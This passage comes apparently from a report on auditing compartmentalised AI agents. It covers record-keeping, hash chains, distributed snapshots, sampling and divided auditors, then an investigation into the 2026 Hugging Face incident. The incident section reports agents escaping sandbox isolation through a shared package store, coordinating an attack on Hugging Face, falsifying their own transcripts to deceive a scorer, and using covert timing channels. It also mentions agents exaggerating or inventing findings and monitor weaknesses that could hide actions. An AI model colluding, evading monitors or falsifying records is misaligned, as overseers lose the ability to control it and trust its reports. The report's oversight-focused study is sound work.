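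The auditor then has to work out how the records fit together. In Shamir's scheme, the pieces are useless without their numbers. If an auditor mixes up the first two agents' pieces in the example above, the same formula gives day 27 instead of day 17, and the auditor can't tell from the answer that it is wrong. Ordinary records need similar labels for who did what and when. If one agent's clock runs ten minutes fast, a reply may seem to come before the question. Some precautions against leaks also make the records harder to join. For example, if the company has given its functions neutral names, the auditor needs a list of what the names mean.

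Reading takes the most work in a large group. An auditor who compares agents two at a time has to check n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and sets of three grow faster still:

| Agents | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 287,280,400 |

The last row is a realistic size, since about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board in the Hugging Face case, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. At one minute per pair, checking every pair would take 500 days without a break. An auditor could instead have one reader go through all the records once. But that reader would have to notice when a line in one record matters because of a line in another, perhaps thousands of pages away. The reader also can't assume the records are accurate. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude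 often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up.

Developers can already read individual records on a large scale. An OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of records from the company's internal coding agents in five months, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. But ten million records would make about 50 trillion pairs, so a monitor working at that scale can compare only some of them and may miss pairs that matter.

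Joining the agents' records also delays the audit. OpenAI's monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, but an auditor who needs several agents' records must wait for the last one. If the payment company tells its release agent the date only the evening before, the auditor has one night to check the complete set. Full investigations take much longer. Anthropic needed ten days to map the GTG-1002 campaign while it banned accounts and warned the targets. The news site The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months.

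An auditor who joins the agents' records holds all the information that the company wanted to keep apart. If the auditor is another copy of the model that runs the three agents, the company has created the fully informed agent that it split the task to avoid. A human auditor can also leak the information, and a thief can get all of it by stealing the joined records instead of breaking into three compartments.

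Shamir described a device that avoids a similar danger. A company signs its cheques with a secret key, and each executive carries a card with one piece of it. The device accepts any three cards, assembles the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. It stores no secrets, so the company doesn't have to guard it against inspection. An audit is harder to arrange this way. The device only has to produce a signature, which doesn't reveal the key. But an auditor who finds a plot has to explain how the three facts fit together, and that explanation contains all three.

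## Giving the auditor a view of the whole

An operator can keep its agents apart and still collect their records in one place. A recorder that the agents can't access copies every input, output and message into a store that none of them can read. At the payment company, the checking agent still can't see the release date, but an auditor can later read its record alongside the release agent's.

The recorder should be a conventional program, because a program that only copies text can't use the three facts that pass through it to plan anything. It shouldn't rely on the agents' own reports either, since a hostile agent would leave things out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) puts the recording in the *harness*, its term for all the code that runs between calls to the model. The harness assembles each context and runs each tool call, so it can copy whatever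 goes in or out without the agent's help.

The record has to cover messages and shared memory as well as final outputs, since an audit of the outputs alone would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs in *AgentLeak*. It should also be automatic, so that a copy survives if the operator deletes something by mistake, as OpenAI did with the message board in the Hugging Face case.

A signal hidden in delivery times will be in the record too, but an auditor has to suspect it in order to find it.

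### What each entry has to contain

Every entry needs a job number. When the engineer splits the payment change among three agents, the software labels the entries from all three, and from any helpers they start, with the same number. Without it, an auditor who finds a suspicious comment in the screening code may not know which exemptions list to compare it with. The software can add the number without putting it in any agent's context, where it might help the agents find one another.

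An entry also needs to record where its data came from. Suppose the checking agent's context contains the sentence "the new version goes live on the 17th". The engineer may have put it in the assignment by mistake, the release agent may have sent it, or the checking agent may have found it in an old file, and each calls for a different response. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness labels each piece of text with its source as it enters the context. The harness has to take the label from the tool call that fetched the text, because the text itself can contain a false claim about its source. In one study they cite, a single planted line defeated a naive origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

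Labels easily disappear when software rewrites the text. Some agents have software that merges old notes in their memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that tested 49 combinations of model and memory system. In 48 of them, a merged note kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on using it. For example, a note saying "exempt refunds under £50 once the engineer approves" might become "exempt refunds under £50".

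To protect the record from alteration, the recorder can link the entries with *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, its fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so someone who changes entry 40 has to recalculate every fingerprint from 40 onwards. An intruder who controls the whole store can do this, or can cut off the latest entries without breaking the chain. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the newest fingerprint to a system that the intruder is unlikely to control as well. A chain of hashes doesn't reveal entries that the recorder failed to write, like those that Jing's system lost. If each agent's software numbers its entries before sending them, the auditor will notice the gaps.

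Hashes can also keep sensitive data out of the parts of the record that many people use. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as *keyed hashes*, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. The company would need a keyed hash to hide the release date, because anyone could calculate ordinary hashes for all thirty possible days and see which one matched.

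### Putting the entries in order

The recorder could stamp each entry with its arrival time, but entries can arrive in the wrong order. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives an example with three programs: A, B and a central scheduler. A sends a request to the scheduler and then a message to B. The message prompts B to send the scheduler its own request, which may arrive before A's.

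Lamport defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written a → b, if

- the same program did *a* and then *b*;
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt; or
- a → c and c → b for some other event *c*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. If *a* → *b*, then *a* could have influenced *b*, but concurrent events could not have influenced each other.

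Programs can track this order with counters. Each program raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A program that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. For example, the release agent reads the calendar at 1 and sends a message at 2. The checking agent's counter is still at 0, so it jumps to 3 when the message arrives, and the agent changes the screening code at 4. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that one event happened before another. If the exemptions agent has exchanged no messages and edits its list at 1, that edit is concurrent with the change to the screening code at 4. To show that one event could have influenced another, the auditor has to find a chain of messages connecting them.

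Such chains help the auditor investigate collusion. Suppose the checking agent weakens the screening of small refunds, and on the same day the exemptions agent adds a thief's account to the refunds list. If a chain of messages connects the two changes, the auditor knows which messages to read. If there is no chain, the match may be a coincidence, the agents may both have acted on something from training or a shared file, or they may have used a channel that the recorder doesn't cover. Coincidence is less likely when the agents match on something hard to guess. If the company drew the release date at random and the checking agent's code takes effect on that day, the auditor should look for a hidden channel.

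### Records from different moments

An auditor may also need to know what each agent holds at a given moment while the agents are still working. Checking them one after another can show a combined state that never existed. Suppose three agents pass around a single editing permit, and only the agent holding it may change the payment software. The permit changes hands at 10:05 and 10:15.

| Time | Checking agent | Exemptions agent | Release agent |
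|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Permit | – | – |
| 10:10 | – | Permit | – |
| 10:20 | – | – | Permit |

If the auditor reads the checking agent at 10:00, the exemptions agent at 10:10 and the release agent at 10:20, each has the permit when it is read, so there seem to be three permits. If the auditor reads the exemptions agent at 10:00, the release agent at 10:10 and the checking agent at 10:20, there seem to be none. Colluding agents could hide an incriminating file this way by always sending it to an agent that the auditor had already read.

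The company could avoid the problem by pausing all three agents and copying everything at once, including messages in transit. This is harder with hundreds of agents, or with agents in the middle of long tool calls. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) showed how to get a consistent picture while the work continues. It compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, where the scene is too wide for one photograph and the birds keep moving.

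Their method uses a special message called a *marker*. The software around any agent can start the snapshot. It records its agent's state and then sends a marker through every outgoing channel before sending anything else. When the software around another agent receives its first marker, it records that agent's state, treats the channel the marker came through as empty, and sends out markers of its own. It then watches its other incoming channels and counts any message that arrives before that channel's marker as in transit. The snapshot is complete once a marker has arrived on every channel.

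Suppose the snapshot starts with the checking agent at 10:04, while it still has the permit. The marker leaves before the permit and reaches the exemptions agent first, because the channel delivers messages in order. The software therefore records the exemptions agent without the permit, and the snapshot shows one permit. If the snapshot starts at 10:06 instead, the checking agent no longer has the permit, and the snapshot shows it either with the exemptions agent or in transit.

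Even a correct snapshot can show a combination of states that never occurred at any instant. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could always have passed through that combination between the start and end of the snapshot, if some concurrent events had happened in a different order. This is enough to detect conditions that stay true once they become true, such as the checking agent having seen the release date (provided nobody wipes its context). If the snapshot shows that the agent has seen the date, it had done so by the time the snapshot ended. If not, the agent hadn't seen the date when the snapshot began, though it may have seen it since. A snapshot proves much less about conditions that come and go, such as two agents having the same file open.

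The method also requires a complete list of channels. If the agents share a temporary folder that the company has not listed, no marker passes through it, and a file waiting there doesn't appear in the snapshot.

### A test of a fuller record

Shah and Kathrotia argue that conventional logs mainly record prompts and tool calls and miss failures that occur when the harness moves information. They list eight such transfers: bringing in results from outside, loading stored material into the context, shortening the context, writing notes to memory, merging those notes, carrying out actions, restoring earlier states, and delegating work to other agents. A transfer can admit unchecked material, lose information in rewriting, or restore only part of an earlier state.

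At every transfer, their software records who acted and with what authority, the inputs and outputs, and the result of any checks. Most checks are simple comparisons. For example, when one agent delegates to another, the software checks that the new agent receives no permission the delegating agent lacks. A few checks need a model, such as one that tests whether a summary still contains the user's restrictions in different words.

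The software was tested on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included a summary that dropped a restriction and an approval reused after the harness had restored an earlier state.

| Type of record | Faulty runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard log of agent events | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| All transfers, simple checks | 91.7% | 0.0% |
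| All transfers, all checks | 98.3% | 0.0% |

With the full record, their software also identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the figure fell to 48.3%, the largest drop from removing any part of the record. The entries averaged 524 bytes, so a record of a thousand transfers takes up about half a megabyte, although the full texts need separate storage. The simple checks typically took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

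The comparison strongly favours the new record because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and planted them in the transfers that their software monitors. A log that omits restored states could hardly reveal a fault in restoring one. The results show that the missing fields matter but are a poor guide to how many real failures the record would catch. Of the monitored transfers, only delegation passes information between agents, and none of the faults was a plan that several agents shared. Shah and Kathrotia also assume that nobody has tampered with the harness, and regard unlogged channels as an open problem.

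### An auditor who reads everything

The most thorough choice is to give a single auditor the whole record, so that it has a chance of recognising any plan that left evidence there. The auditor then has all three facts, but the company can limit what the auditor does with them. It can start a fresh auditing agent for each job, give it no tools or memory, and let it return only "clear" or "look at this". A single answer carries one bit, which is too little to reveal the release date.

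If the answer is "look at this", the engineer can read the joined records, because they wrote the three facts into the assignments and already know them. The auditor then doesn't have to explain a plot to someone who shouldn't know the details. If the company suspects the person or model that divided the task, it needs another reader.

A dishonest or careless auditor can still answer "clear" when there is a plot. The company can estimate how often this happens by planting invented plots in old records and counting how many the auditor misses. It should also use a different model for the auditor than for the agents.

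### Reading a random sample

If reading every record would take too long, the auditor can pick jobs at random and join all the agents' records for those jobs only. Suppose the auditor reads each job with probability p, and k of the jobs are bad. The chance that every bad job escapes is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of reading at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Bad jobs | 10% sample | 20% sample | 50% sample |
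|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 67.2% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 89.3% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 98.8% | more than 99.9% |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every bad job it reads. If it recognises only half of them, a 10% sample works like a 5% one, and the chance of catching at least one of ten bad jobs falls from 65.1% to 40.1%.

Sampling therefore works well against a saboteur that needs to succeed many times but badly against one that needs to succeed only once. The payment company could read every job that affects fraud screening and sample the rest. It should draw the sample after the work is finished, so that no agent can learn in advance which jobs the auditor will read.

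The auditor has to sample whole jobs, not individual records. If it picked each agent's record separately with a 10% chance, it would get all three records for a given job only once in a thousand. With ten bad jobs, its chance of seeing at least one complete would be about 1%, compared with 65.1% when it samples whole jobs. Plans that span several jobs cause the same problem. If the checking agent plants a flaw in March and the release agent uses it in June, a 10% sample will include both jobs only 1% of the time. Jobs that change the same code should therefore share a second identifier so that the auditor can join them too.

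### Dividing the record among auditors

An operator that doesn't want any auditor to know everything can give several auditors different parts of the record. An auditor can recognise a plan only if the part it sees includes enough of the facts the plan combines, so the right division depends on which harms the operator fears.

In a larger project with six agents, the danger might be a plan that combines facts from any two of them. The company can put the agents into three pairs and give each of three auditors the records of a different two pairs. Whichever two agents are involved, at least one auditor has both of their records, and each auditor reads only four of the six. But no auditor has all the records behind a plan that takes one fact from each pair. The payment company has the same problem, because the plan it fears uses a fact from each of its three agents. Two auditors with different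 parts of the record could uncover that plan only by sharing what they had read.

### *Artificial Organisations*

Auditors can also look for different faults in the same piece of work, which is the approach in Waites's *Artificial Organisations*. In his document-writing system, the Corroborator checks the Composer's drafts against the sources, and the Critic judges them without the sources. (Four other agents deal with the user, assign the work, organise the documents and shorten long histories.)

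If the Corroborator finds an unsupported claim, the draft goes back to the Composer. Otherwise it goes to the Critic, which scores it out of 100. A draft that scores below the threshold, typically 85, also goes back to the Composer. The Composer sees all the earlier feedback when it revises.

Of Waites's 474 tasks, 327 (69%) were completed. The Corroborator found fabrication in 381 of 733 drafts (52%). In the 98 projects with complete review cycles and scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first draft and the last. The average improvement was 79% of a project's first score.

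The nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts doesn't show, as Waites thinks it does, that the Corroborator was telling good drafts from bad. Tossing a coin would also reject about half. A verdict of fabrication also doesn't always mean that a claim was false. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory, and Waites reports that some of the features they described existed but were undocumented.

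The 79% figure is also hard to interpret. The scores come from the same Critic whose feedback guided the revisions, so the Composer may have learned to raise its scores without writing better documents. Since a project normally continues until its score reaches the threshold, the last score would tend to be higher than the first even if the Critic scored at random. Averaging percentages gives great weight to projects that started with low scores. One project's rise from 28 to 92, for example, counts as a 229% improvement.

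In that project, the Composer had to write a literature review but had only a list of search results. It first invented themes for the papers, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. On its second attempt, the Composer pointed out the problem and asked for clarification but wrote no review. Its third attempt only listed the papers and scored 28. On the fourth, it openly refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, which raised the score to 85, and a more developed version scored 92. Waites says nobody had instructed the Composer to refuse. But its standing instructions forbade fabrication, and it had access to theoretical writing about how institutions encourage honesty, so the exchange between the agents may not have caused the refusal.

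The study had no control group and used only Claude 4.5 models, so Waites proposes comparing the system with a single agent that does all the work, with a version that tells the Critic to ignore the sources instead of withholding them, and with versions that run on other developers' models. The paper explains at the start that the system drafted it under his direction and with his corrections. The appendix still includes a note that the Corroborator "need not object" to certain technical claims he personally vouches for.

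Even a controlled version of this experiment would answer only part of the payment company's question, because the Corroborator and the Critic both read the complete draft and look for different weaknesses in it. An auditor looking for a scattered plan doesn't have the complete plan, and dividing the record further makes the plan harder to see.

### Making auditors harder to win over

Another reason to divide auditors is that the party they inspect may win one of them over. Economists have studied this risk as *capture*, in which a regulator ends up serving the firm it is supposed to regulate. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who look after their own interests, and shows that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several of them can limit the damage each can do.

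As a simplified example, suppose a firm has two hidden cost savings. If a regulator conceals one, the firm keeps £10 million that it would otherwise pass on to customers, and if both stay hidden it keeps £30 million. A single regulator who knows about both can demand a bribe of up to £30 million. Now suppose two regulators each know about only one saving and can't tell whether the other will stay silent. To be sure the firm accepts, each can ask for at most £10 million, because its silence may be worth no more than that. The two bribes come to at most £20 million, so the government can outbid them with smaller rewards for honest reporting than it would need with a single regulator.

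Laffont and Martimort's result depends on their assumption that regulators make only offers the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics. In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that having two regulators reduced the firm's gains from its private information but also made the allocation of resources less efficient.

The parallel with AI auditors is loose. It is unclear what an agent could offer an auditing model, and a model that shares the agents' aims needs no bribe. Two auditors that run the same model may also be able to predict each other's choices, which would remove the uncertainty that keeps the bribes small. The argument is more convincing when the auditors are people from different departments, or models from different developers that see different parts of the record.

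### When the agents belong to different organisations

A joint record is only possible where someone can record all the agents. If the payment company's exemptions agent negotiates refund rules with a shop's agent, the company can record both sides of the conversation, but it can't see what the shop's agent read beforehand, what else that agent was doing, or which other agents it told.

The Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute to study this problem. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no authority in charge. An organisation can inspect everything only in the first situation. In the other two, they warn, interactions between agents can produce failures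 that no single organisation's controls can address.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, gives the example of two companies' pricing agents. One raises a price by a dollar, the other does the same, and each sees that its rival matches increases instead of undercutting them. They can then keep raising prices without exchanging a message. Each company's record shows its own agent responding to the market, and neither company can examine the other agent's reasoning.

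Organisations that agree on shared rules can require every member to provide monitoring data. An auditor can then check all the agents for signs such as synchronised price changes, and trigger an automatic halt if a pattern is suspicious. This group-level audit across companies has the same drawback as one within a company. Whoever holds the combined data knows a great deal about every member, so competitors have good reasons not to hand theirs over.

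On the open internet, nobody can require anyone to provide data, and an organisation may not even know how many parties it is dealing with, because one agent can pose as many. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says an organisation can respond by restricting its agents to narrow tasks and few tools, or by letting them deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second response depends on shared systems for checking identity and reputation, which are not yet widely established.

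Two companies that don't want to share their records can still prepare for a later investigation. Each can number the messages between their agents and regularly send the other the newest fingerprint from its own chain of records. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about what the records contain. If something goes wrong and both companies open their records, each can tell whether the other has changed any entries covered by the fingerprints.

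## Investigating after the separation fails

When agents that should be separate communicate anyway, investigators have to work out which of them took part, what they told one another and what they did as a result. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented case so far. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another cooperated for days, and three outside investigators then had to reconstruct what had happened from records kept for other purposes.

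### What the isolation was for

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own complete task and an isolated virtual computer, or sandbox. OpenAI wanted the agents to work independently and without internet access. The incident shows how barriers between agents can fail and what an investigator then has to work with, but it doesn't test the kind of split the payment company is considering, because OpenAI had not divided a job or a secret among the agents.

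The sandboxes were separate, but the agents in them installed software from one shared package store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many tests and training runs were deliberately set up to use the same login for the store. Agents could see traces of what others had requested and leave notes for one another.

Most of the agents that improvised a channel were stuck. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Dividing work badly between agents could also leave an agent stuck. OpenAI also believes that training its models to work in teams made them more likely to improvise channels where it had provided none.

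### Warnings that nobody put together

The agents had been leaving one another notes since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the notes. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

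On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team replaced it two days later, which erased the notes, and testing resumed on 7 July. Different people had each seen part of the problem. Contrary to Anderson's account, some OpenAI staff had noticed this first board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

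On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Before the attack began, 533 agents had used the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part.

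Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security team found Hugging Face credentials only after an alert on 19 July. The credentials were among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they established the connection by comparing it. By then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week had passed since the agents first misbehaved, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

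OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had they been running on these tests. OpenAI checked this after the incident, having already used what it learned to help the monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. The claim is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others wrote that the attack was outside their task. Someone reading a single transcript (the record of one agent's actions and reasoning) could have seen that something was wrong, but the investigators needed the joined records to find out how many agents were involved, who organised them and how the idea spread.

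### Two planned days that became six

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mainly about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and cooperated, and whether they had concealed anything. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

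The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI had handled the incident, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but Greenblatt confirms that nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

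The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had cut up to share. Once reassembled, the entries came to roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, plus a few thousand items that the investigators couldn't classify with confidence. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

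OpenAI invited them back in early August. They now had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the agent for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

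OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300 for a third visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Messages traced to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 280 | not tested |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 3 of 15 about the attack |
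| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 99 of 100 on any subject |

The larger set also changed what the investigators understood. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. That agent had handed its research to a second agent with a similar name, the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. The investigators also discovered that agents had altered parts of the transcripts, changes that an earlier search for deception had missed.

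The fuller set also helped with a question Anderson had left open, whether any agent had tried to report the others. The investigators' search found three to six agents that had considered telling a person, and none that did. One thought reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no obvious way to do it. Some agents declined to join the attack or vetoed particular tactics, but these objections rarely changed what the group did.

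The analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, or roughly $308 per transcript. These figures include work on the message board and repeated searches of the same material, but not the time of the investigators or the OpenAI staff who helped them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. OpenAI raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that increase, six days would not have been enough.

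### Using one record to check another

The sampling test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. If the transcripts were complete, each message on the board should also appear in one of them, at the point where an agent wrote it.

On the third visit they drew a new sample of 100 messages, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. For 93 messages, it found the exact action that had produced each one. For another six, it identified the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or because a reset of the agent's sandbox had erased the relevant part. It found no author for the remaining message.

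The agents in the set had written 99 of the 100 messages, so few agents were missing altogether. Only 93 of the messages appeared in the transcripts, so parts of the known agents' activity were missing too. Greenblatt puts the first figure at "well over 95%" and the second at a bit over 90%. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 95% to 100% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second, so the sample alone doesn't quite establish "well over 95%". The second estimate has some independent support, since a different method suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity.

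The test misses agents that read the board but never posted and agents that communicated only in other ways, because neither leaves a message to sample. It also depends on the AI agent's matches being right.

### What remained uncertain

At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. Activity had therefore fallen a long way before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone.

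Some communication took place outside the main board. The agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package store. The investigators found this estimate believable but did not check it carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that ran the store. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board before it was copied, but they can't rule it out.

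The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. To put events in order, the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, and used those to estimate when the other actions took place. For example, if an agent saw a clock at 14:00 and again ten steps later at 14:30, they would place the third step at 14:09. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But this tested the method where known times were plentiful, and the worst estimate was still about nine hours out, an error large enough to reverse the order of two discoveries. The investigators found three agents that seemed to have made one of the group's breakthroughs before the agent that announced it, but they could not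 rule out that the times were wrong.

Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, while experimenting with making the record differ from what they had done. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but their search had missed several of the obvious ones, and a skilful alteration would be harder to find.

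OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which appears to contradict this finding. The two statements may refer to different runs or to different kinds of alteration. An agent can add a false entry to a log without changing the existing entries. A hash chain would not help with that, because it only protects entries from later changes.

The investigators couldn't read so much material themselves, so AI agents did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. These analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, one analyst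 failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

All the main analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They had good reason to use it, since OpenAI provided it free and at high speed, but an analyst running another developer's model would have been a useful check. The investigators also ran twelve searches across the whole set but did not have time to review all the results, including much of what the searches found about how the agents organised themselves.

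For a thorough investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data. Neither was possible here, because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents and the training data was outside the agreed scope. The report therefore gives a fairly good account of what the agents did but much less explanation of why they were disposed to do it.

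### What a joint record would have saved

If OpenAI had kept a joint record from the start, with every entry labelled by test, agent and time, the investigators could have begun with the complete set of transcripts, which they instead received 17 days after their first visit started. They would not have had to estimate when each action happened or search millions of tokens to find out who wrote a message. A record stored where the agents couldn't reach it would also have survived the resets.

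Copying each agent's inputs and outputs would have left some gaps. One agent had left a program running that posted at least one of the sampled messages hours after the agent's last recorded action. The recorder therefore also has to cover whatever the agents share, such as the package store, and note which sandbox each request came from.

Even with a perfect record, somebody would still have had to interpret about 1,300 very long transcripts, probably with the help of the same unreliable analysts. The investigators don't say how much of the $400,000 they spent on reconstructing the record and how much on understanding it, but the length of the transcripts suggests that understanding it took the larger part. The record would still have contained the false entries and lacked the conversations on outside services. A better record also wouldn't have made anyone act on it. OpenAI's staff saw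 the message board in May and again in June, and testing continued.

The payment company could run the sampling test before anything goes wrong. Once a month it could draw 100 entries from the places its agents share and look for the action that produced each one. Any entry without a match would point to a lost piece of the record, an unrecorded program, or an agent that nobody knew had access. A person could do this for three agents in an afternoon.

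### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from reaching the package store on 20 July and later removed their connection to it completely. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI promises two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that a single failure doesn't open a route out. It also promises to isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes share. These measures address the weakness the agents used. Because the sandboxes shared the store, they could keep the agents apart only as well as the store did.

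OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are called out at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Its incident-reporting rules will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a warning sign by itself, which would have covered what the responders saw in June. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

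In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with stricter separation, which it described three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in training now work with stored copies of web pages, with no connection to the live internet, and that only authorised agents may communicate. OpenAI had other agents attack these defences, and some still exchanged messages between isolated tasks through a covert channel in the timing of a shared processor. OpenAI then fixed flaws in the software that isolates the sandboxes and added checks for attempts to collaborate.

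According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in the monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has continued to search its records from before and after the attack, and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

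## How compartments have affected oversight in human organisations

Companies have run groups of AI agents for only a few years, so there is little evidence about how compartments affect the people overseeing those agents. Governments have divided secrets among officials for much longer, and inquiries into serious failures have sometimes published what the overseers could and couldn't see. In one well-documented American case, secrecy rules kept cost analysts from seeing figures they would normally have reviewed. In another, several agencies held pieces of the same evidence and nobody was in charge of combining them.

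### The A-12 and the analysts who couldn't read its accounts

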